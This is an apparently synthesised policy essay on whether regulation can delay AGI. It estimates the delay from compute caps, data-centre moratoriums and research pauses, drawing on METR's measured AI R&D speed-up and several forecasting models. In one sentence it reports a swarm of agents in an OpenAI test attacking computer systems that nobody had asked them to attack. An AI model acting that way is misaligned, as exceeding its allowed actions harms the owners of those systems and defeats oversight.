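# Can Regulation Slow the Arrival of AGI, or Only Buy Time to Prepare?

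## The claim that regulation can delay AGI but not prevent it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Several companies are trying to build both. Governments could slow them by limiting the chips a company may use, requiring it to pass outside tests before it trains a stronger model, forbidding it from using its newest models for AI research, or agreeing with other governments on a ceiling for everyone.

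Many people who want AGI regulation believe that it can delay AGI but not prevent it. On this view, the value of regulation depends on how people use the extra time.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, made a detailed case of this kind in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, its researchers held that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040. The group's announcement said that it would have come in 2030 without the agreement. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the ten-year delay is what it thinks two determined governments could achieve.

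In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains why the delay has to end. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. A government could cheat by hiding a small share of its chips and using them to catch up. Training also gets cheaper every year, so eventually a university laboratory will be able to do what now takes a data centre the size of a city. Alexander estimates that these pressures limit the delay to between one and a few decades.

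Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He calls his approach pacing, which means slowing the growth of the most advanced models' abilities without stopping it.

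### From the pause letter to pacing

The idea of slowing AI on purpose was unpopular for a long time. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that even people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed it. Grace used "slowing" to cover a general loss of speed (from less funding, for example), a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until researchers could be confident of their safety, which for some systems might mean a permanent end. Grace also disputed that valuable technologies always get built. The counterexamples include human cloning and the strep A vaccine, whose human trials the US drug regulator banned from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed half a million people a year.

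A few months later, in 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Researchers in AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter overlooked the harm AI was already doing. No general pause followed.

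Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as still saying that others would go ahead regardless. By September, two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm of agents in an OpenAI test had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

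Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September essay, but governments did not. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China said the proposal came out of a "Cold War playbook". In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

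### Four answers

Some people doubt that regulation can slow AGI by much. Grace's list of objections already included futility in 2022, and Amodei's January remark is another example. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made a more technical argument that limits on giant data centres leave researchers free to talk, and that they will probably find and publish a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. Another replied that about 90% of progress in methods itself depends on large-scale computing. If so, limits on chips would slow that progress too. How much such limits can delay AGI depends heavily on which commenter is right. The first commenter still called for stricter rules, including rules on publishing.

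Grace suspected that people who call slowing AI futile mistakenly treat any delay short of forever as zero. Real delays are finite, and their length has to be estimated. The point is sound, but it shows only that a delay might be worth something and gives no reason to think it would be long.

Kokotajlo's group, Amodei and now Altman and Hassabis hold that delay is possible and worth having. So does Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. They disagree about how much delay is needed. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small takes many years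 of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time, and Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. Amodei appears to believe that good choices at home could achieve most of the needed risk reduction. This political disagreement reflects a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

Others want to prevent AGI. The commenter who distrusted limits on data centres would prefer a blanket ban on new models, and puts the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the laboratories carry on roughly as they have. Prevention and delay overlap, though, because a ban with a condition for lifting it is a delay of unknown length. Lifland says he wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and Amodei would stop if he came to believe that nobody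 could do so.

Others argue that delay does more harm than good, for several reasons. Trump fears losing a race. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed the September call. Grace had collected further reasons: careful developers would slow down and leave the field to reckless ones, safety research may be most effective right before the dangerous systems arrive, and advanced AI might protect humanity from other disasters. Semafor's *View* reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, also dislike the 2040 plan.

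Alexander supports the plan but takes the general worry seriously. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. As a delay goes on, he argues, the danger from AI falls while dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics accumulate. Once those accumulated dangers match the danger from AI, the delay has lasted too long. He guesses that this takes decades. He replies to the accelerationists that the world would still grow faster under the plan than in the fast scenario they imagine. He acknowledges that this reply works only if AI is as powerful as he expects, and writes that if it is not, "I'm wrong about everything".

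### What a rule can change

People in this debate often switch between three meanings of "delay." A rule may change when AGI arrives. It may change the length of the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Or it may change how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives.

Suppose that, without new rules, AI fully automates software engineering in January 2029, AGI arrives that July, and AI overtakes the top experts in January 2030. Each of the hypothetical rules below changes only one of three quantities.

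| Rule | AGI arrives | Takeoff period | Preparation on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | July 2029 | 12 months | Baseline |
| A one-year halt to all AI development in 2027, during which nobody prepares | July 2030 | 12 months | Baseline |
| A speed limit that begins only once AGI exists and adds a year | July 2029 | 24 months | Baseline |
| A duty on hospitals and power companies to repair known software flaws by the end of 2028 | July 2029 | 12 months | Better |

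The example assumes that work resumes exactly where it stopped. In practice, companies might keep buying chips during the halt and make up some of the lost time afterward.

Actual proposals usually change more than one part of the timeline. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland's group estimates with its own forecasting model that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The gap between the two milestones would therefore grow by very roughly two months.

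In Alexander's summary of the 2040 plan, companies reach AI at the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s and then hold it there while they work on alignment. AGI, in the sense used here, therefore arrives years before 2040, and much of the plan's effect is to lengthen the takeoff. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that the aim was for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If Amodei is right about the bacteria, delay is more useful at this stage, since researchers would be working with systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It is also harder to achieve, because companies and countries give up more with each month of restraint than they would have earlier.

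### Where AI progress comes from

How long a rule delays AGI depends on which source of progress it affects. The most tangible source is compute, which means either the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, or the number of operations they perform. Training a model with more operations generally makes it more capable. Another source is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For example, a company with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

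Effective compute for AI grew at least tenfold a year over the past ten years, according to figures from Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, which the Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises. Better chips gave about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, and better training methods contributed a further factor of 3 to 6. Growth in spending must account for the remaining factor of at least 1.1 to 2.2. On these numbers, methods contributed more than chips did. Rules on chips would affect methods only indirectly, to the extent that researchers need chips to test their ideas.

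The newest source is AI itself, as models now write code for the laboratories, run experiments and help analyse the results. In recursive self-improvement, AI models do the research that produces their more capable successors. Its full form, with no human in the loop, does not exist yet. Running finished models (inference) also takes chips, so a company with more compute can have more models doing research.

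The best outside evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, improvement is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

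According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly to AI assisting human researchers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

These numbers are uncertain. METR says the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff at Anthropic said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, also found a clear acceleration on several measures, which it dates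 to the first reasoning models in 2024, and it gives the same warning about tasks that are hard to check. It seems fairly safe to say that progress has sped up, but it is unclear whether the pace has doubled outside programming and mathematics.

Forecasts have shortened accordingly. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz surveys the forecasts that followed METR's report and warns that forecasters are predicting different milestones. He puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half.

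If forecasts like these are roughly right, an extra year would lengthen the remaining time by a third or a half. The forecasts also leave little time for slow legislation. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. At the pace METR measured, if a law takes a year to pass, Anthropic makes as much progress in that time as it previously made in two years.

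## How much delay limits on computing power produce

A cap on training compute limits how many operations anyone may use to train a single model. Three numbers give a rough estimate of the delay: how many years away AGI would be without the cap, how fast compute is growing, and how fast methods are improving. The estimate assumes that AGI arrives once effective compute reaches some fixed level. Nobody knows that level, but the estimate doesn't depend on knowing it.

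### Freezing compute

Suppose that compute for the largest training runs grows 4.8-fold a year and that methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 14.4-fold a year. If AGI is five years away at that pace, it requires about 620,000 times today's effective compute. Now suppose that a rule freezes the size of training runs. Better methods have to supply the whole factor of 620,000, and at three-fold a year they need about twelve years. In general, the freeze multiplies the remaining wait by

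(ln 4.8 + ln 3) / ln 3 ≈ 2.4

where the logarithms turn yearly growth factors into rates that add up. A two-year wait becomes about five years.

Newer figures for compute barely change this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute has grown five-fold a year since 2020, which raises the multiplier to 2.5. The figure for methods matters more and is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is ten-fold a year, counting better training data as well as better algorithms, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two-fold and fifty-fold. With compute growing five-fold a year, the freeze works out as follows.

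| Yearly gain from methods | Wait multiplied by | A two-year wait becomes | A five-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 16.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.9 years | 12.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 50-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 years | 7.1 years |

On Ho's best guess, then, freezing compute today would delay an AGI that is two years away by about 17 months.

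Estimates of how fast methods improve vary so much because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would mean that methods improve more than 200-million-fold a year. Less fragile estimates still disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between three-fold and four-fold a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives six-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

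MIRI's figure is probably too high for this purpose. It measures how much less compute developers need to match an ability that an earlier model already had. Part of that reduction comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation requires a more capable model to learn from, and under a freeze nobody would be training bigger ones. Progress would then depend on methods that surpass the best existing model with the same compute, and these may well improve more slowly.

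The length of the delay also depends on how long the wait would have been without a limit, which is uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing a single assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Compute growth may also slow without regulation. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly six-fold in 2023. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute takes an extra year to arrange, although laboratories could keep training runs growing five-fold a year for another year or two by shifting chips from other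 uses. If compute would have grown only 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve three-fold a year, a freeze multiplies the wait by 1.8 instead of 2.5.

Real caps would also probably be set above the size of today's largest training run, since a government that wants companies' consent will leave them some room. Suppose the cap is ten times that size and AGI is two years away. If the largest run grows five-fold a year, companies reach the cap after 17 months, so it slows progress only during what would have been the last seven months. The delay is then about ten months if methods improve three-fold a year and five months if they improve ten-fold. A freeze today would delay AGI by about 35 months in the first case and 17 in the second.

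### Research needs compute too

All of this assumes that methods improve as fast under a cap as without one. They may improve more slowly under a cap, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute is the only thing that research needs. Their yardstick is METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of methods, A. Efficiency improves according to an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

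dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. All growth in the horizon therefore comes from growth in compute, partly directly through bigger training runs and partly through experiments. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

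Under that equation, a complete freeze of training and experiments causes a far longer delay than the simple calculation gives. If β = 1 and methods were improving three-fold a year when the freeze began, efficiency would then rise by a fixed amount each year instead of tripling. After five years it would be about 6.5 times its starting level, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling.

A cap on the size of training runs causes much less delay in this model because it does not limit experiments. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which means that training and experiments contribute about equally to progress when both grow at the same rate. A cap that stops only the growth of training runs would then roughly double the wait, close to the result of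 the simple calculation for methods improving three- to ten-fold. To slow methods as well, a rule has to limit a company's total stock of chips or how much of it the company may use for research.

To test part of its theory, the paper compares language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family were built with nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient ratio of data to size, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. The paper calls this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families. The evidence also bears only on the link from training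 compute to the horizon. The claim that matters most for a cap, that experiments are the bottleneck for better methods, remains an assumption.

The paper forecasts the effects of a slowdown that OpenAI expected. The company's spending plans, as reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, this delays agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, agents that complete week-long tasks half the time are delayed by seven years instead of two.

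### Good ideas from small machines

A few months earlier, Peter Barnett of MIRI had published *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), whose conclusion was less encouraging for supporters of caps. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training (the main phase of training on large amounts of text) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

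Barnett then asked which improvements researchers could still have made under two kinds of cap. A cap on operations limits how many operations each researcher or company may use in a period, such as a month. A cap on hardware limits the speed of the chips they may own. The two caps restrict different research. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, took almost no operations to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The first Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, were trained on a single machine with eight much older chips.

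About half of the 36 improvements could have been developed under a cap as strict as the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow improvement in methods dramatically, and thinks the same of US export controls on chips. He adds that the improvements are taking more compute. Among those that took a significant number of operations, the number needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level may slow progress, although it would still be far below what companies use to train their best models.

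Barnett's findings seem to contradict those of Whitfill's group, but much of the disagreement comes from what they count. If half of all good ideas need only a few chips, it's hard to see how compute could be the bottleneck for ideas. But Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea. He points out that this leaves out failed attempts and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a much larger model. These may account for most of the compute used. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A company with a hundred ideas that each took little compute to develop therefore still needs more compute to learn which ones work.

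Counting ideas also treats them as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by researchers at MIT, attributes most of a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency to two changes: the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The other improvements they tested gave less than a ten-fold gain in total. The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending that trend to 10²³ operations. Researchers under Barnett's caps could therefore have invented the Transformer but missed most of its benefit.

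This supports Whitfill's group, but not conclusively. The MIT researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ operations, so they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to get their main figure. They also left out post-training, the later phase when developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Better data may account for much of the measured progress, and a cap on training runs does little to stop companies from buying or producing better data. Ho, writing in early 2026, observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks data explains better.

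Barnett thinks his count may exaggerate the effect of a cap, because the researchers he looked at had no reason to economise on compute. Under a real cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. On balance, a freeze on all research compute would probably slow the development of new methods a good deal, while a limit on the largest training runs would slow it only a little.

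### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that adding researchers, human or artificial, does not speed up AI progress. This rules out the scenario many people worry about most, a software-only singularity, in which AI systems that do research improve AI faster and faster without extra chips. When they let human labour matter too, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that check assumes hiring continues at an ordinary rate, and they say their model holds only until a software-only speed-up begins.

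AI progress may already have begun to depend slightly less on compute. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that was not caused by faster growth in training compute, which fits badly with a model in which progress follows compute alone. Compute used for experiments could explain some of the speed-up.

Research by AI agents also weakens Barnett's case for compute, since a large number of agents could work through ideas that take little compute to test much faster than people could. But a limit on a company's total compute, unlike a cap on its largest training run, restricts the number of both agents and experiments it can run.

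*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this delay. It assumes that once AI has fully automated software engineering, the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is, multiplied by the square root of research compute, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace. By default, compute doubles every six months, and at equal compute the most capable AI does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start.

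Suppose the takeoff would last twelve months in this model. Freezing compute on the first day stretches it to only about 17 months, because AI keeps getting better at research even on the same chips. Cutting research compute to a quarter and holding it there stretches it to almost three years. At that stage, taking chips away from research adds much more time than forbidding companies to add more. The result depends on the square root, an assumption nobody has tested on AI researchers.

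Other work suggests that these limits might produce more delay. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a laboratory with fewer chips needs better methods than an unrestricted one to reach the same ability, so by then it has used up more of the easy ideas and the next one is harder to find. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress, since two teams may come up with the same idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems that do research will be good at improving benchmark scores and much worse at breakthroughs, though a narrow system might find one by chance.

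After looking into the evidence, Ho thinks an explosive software speed-up is less likely than he did before, because so much past progress depended on scale. But he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a single year at about 15%. With a gain that large, a cap on training runs would delay AGI very little.

### Why a fixed threshold loses force

A law has to state its compute cap as a number, and a fixed cap permits more capable models each year as methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous model takes ten times the permitted compute today. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a developer can train the model legally in just over two years. With a factor of ten the wait is one year, and with a factor of 60 it is about seven months.

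To hold capabilities where they are, the cap would have to fall as fast as methods improve, so the law would soon cover much smaller machines. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If methods improve three-fold a year, a job that needs 100,000 chips would need only one after about ten and a half years. At ten-fold a year, it would take five. Neither trend would probably last that long, but regulators would lose track of the hardware well before one chip was enough, because they can watch a few huge data centres but not every office with a rack of chips. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

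A fixed threshold also covers more models over time as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That year, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold triggers inspections instead of a ban, as it does in some laws, inspectors will have more models to check, and many of those models will no longer be near the frontier.

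Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts regularly revise the compute cap. The panel would lower it whenever a new model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without the full approval of Parliament. Regular revisions would keep the cap roughly current, but each would come after someone had already trained the more efficient model. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and this lag is another reason to have one.

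A cap on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. If that model can do AI research, its owner can use it to keep improving methods without a training run exceeding the cap.

### Data-centre moratoriums

Governments can also limit the supply of compute by refusing to permit new data centres. In the United States this has become the most popular restriction on AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to AGI. Voters worry about electricity and water, the loss of land, and noise (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures were on ballots in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters chose restrictions in all but one.

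Many of these measures are narrow. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that some apply only to projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that already have approval. A limit of 25 megawatts would rule out a frontier site, since the largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, 40 times as much. But developers can build elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute cites such moves as a reason for the temporary national moratorium it supports.

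New York has gone further than any other state. Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a data center moratorium in May (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026), but in July she imposed one for a year and made it a centrepiece of her campaign. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that it halts new projects above 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, and that large electricity users were then seeking to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

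Texas may matter more, because so much construction is happening there. Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centres during an energy audit, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy group More Perfect Union. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, promised an immediate statewide moratorium. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes her proposal as a stopgap until the legislature can pass restrictions.

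By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills and more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions, blocking or delaying projects worth an estimated $64 billion, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national pause. It would cover building and upgrading AI data centres and would depend on future federal regulation, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026).

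Even a national moratorium on data centre construction would probably delay AGI only briefly. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only months, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would shift money into research or future power supplies. The growth rates used above imply a similar delay. A one-year halt in compute growth, followed by a return to five-fold annual growth, would delay AGI by about seven months if methods improve three-fold a year, or about five months if they improve ten-fold. Companies could shorten the delay further by stockpiling chips during the pause.

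The delay also comes late, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If a moratorium on new projects began in January 2027 and spared those already under construction, new sites would keep opening until about the start of 2029. Hassabis forecast in October 2026 that AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2029. If he is right, a moratorium would not make much difference to when AGI arrives unless it also stopped half-built sites, as the federal bill seems to intend.

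## How much delay rules on AI companies' research produce

Governments can also restrict how companies use the chips they already have, for example by limiting how much compute they use for AI research and which models they use to help with it. Existing AI laws barely regulate either.

### What existing laws restrict

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test the models, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. But the Act doesn't limit how much compute a company may train with or how soon it may build a stronger model, and it largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market.

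California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #179 Part 2*, both laws require companies to publish safety frameworks and report on their models, the risks of using them internally, and incidents. A company can do all of this and still train at full speed. Amodei, whose company supported the state laws, wrote in June that transparency alone was no longer enough.

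Any delay from these laws is therefore indirect. For instance, a company might hold back a model it would be embarrassed to describe. Mowshowitz doubts that even this pressure has much effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that no law explicitly forbids a company from letting a self-improving AI run indefinitely and releasing whatever it produces.

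Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to require tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests could keep dangerous models from the public. Whether they slow progress depends on when companies have to pass them. If a company has to pass them only before selling a model, it can meanwhile use that model internally to build the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about release delays in general and does not count them as pacing.

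The US government can act quickly with powers it already has. On a Friday in June, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, written a week later when the models were still offline, describes this as a pause in deployment. A limit on research would need a different legal basis. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog notes that no US statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The most likely candidates are the Defense Production Act and an emergency-powers law that the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, but nobody has used either to control the pace of a technology.

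A Democrat and a Republican in Congress have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the state framework into federal law and add an emergency power to shut models down. Mowshowitz notes that it does not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any level, and that it would permanently override state laws. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to agree on a pacing framework themselves and let third parties verify it, because AI was moving so fast. New York had passed one of the country's two main frontier AI laws less than a year before.

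### A pause

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. The group thinks the government could start almost immediately, although some versions of the rules may need Congress to act.

The simplest rule is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies could check compliance. Because a pause needs little preparation, the group regards it as a stopgap until the government has something better.

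A pause gains time at the level of capability AI has reached when the pause begins. Companies could weaken it by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models. Even if every company complies, a pause usually delays later milestones by less time than it lasts, because companies keep buying chips and the accumulated computing power, called a compute overhang, speeds up research afterwards.

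A model by the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is simple enough to show by how much. It covers the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a company's research capacity doubles every year. Suppose that all capability research stops for the first *d* months of the takeoff while compute keeps growing. The takeoff then ends in month *T*, where

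2^(T/12) = 2^1.5 − 1 + 2^(d/12)

The term 2^1.5 − 1, about 1.83, is the total amount of research the takeoff requires. A company that starts on time begins with a capacity of 1 and finishes when its capacity reaches 2.83. A company that starts a year late begins with a capacity of 2 and has to reach 3.83, which happens 23.2 months after the on-time start date. It does 18 months' worth of work in a little over 11 months, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. This figure and those in the table below are calculated from Gan's equations.

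The same pause produces more delay if it comes later. Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from the start of the takeoff to its end. At the halfway point, AI does research about three times as fast as it did at the start with the same compute. At full speed, companies reach that point after 15 months and finish three months later. A 12-month pause at the halfway point delays the end by almost 11 months, because so little work remains for the extra chips to speed up.

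An early pause can do harm. After a 12-month pause at the start, companies cover the second half of the scale, the most dangerous stretch, in 2.1 months, compared with 2.9 months without any rule. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may leave people with no more time during it, or with less. Since nobody can predict that period exactly, the essay favors limits that a government can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position.

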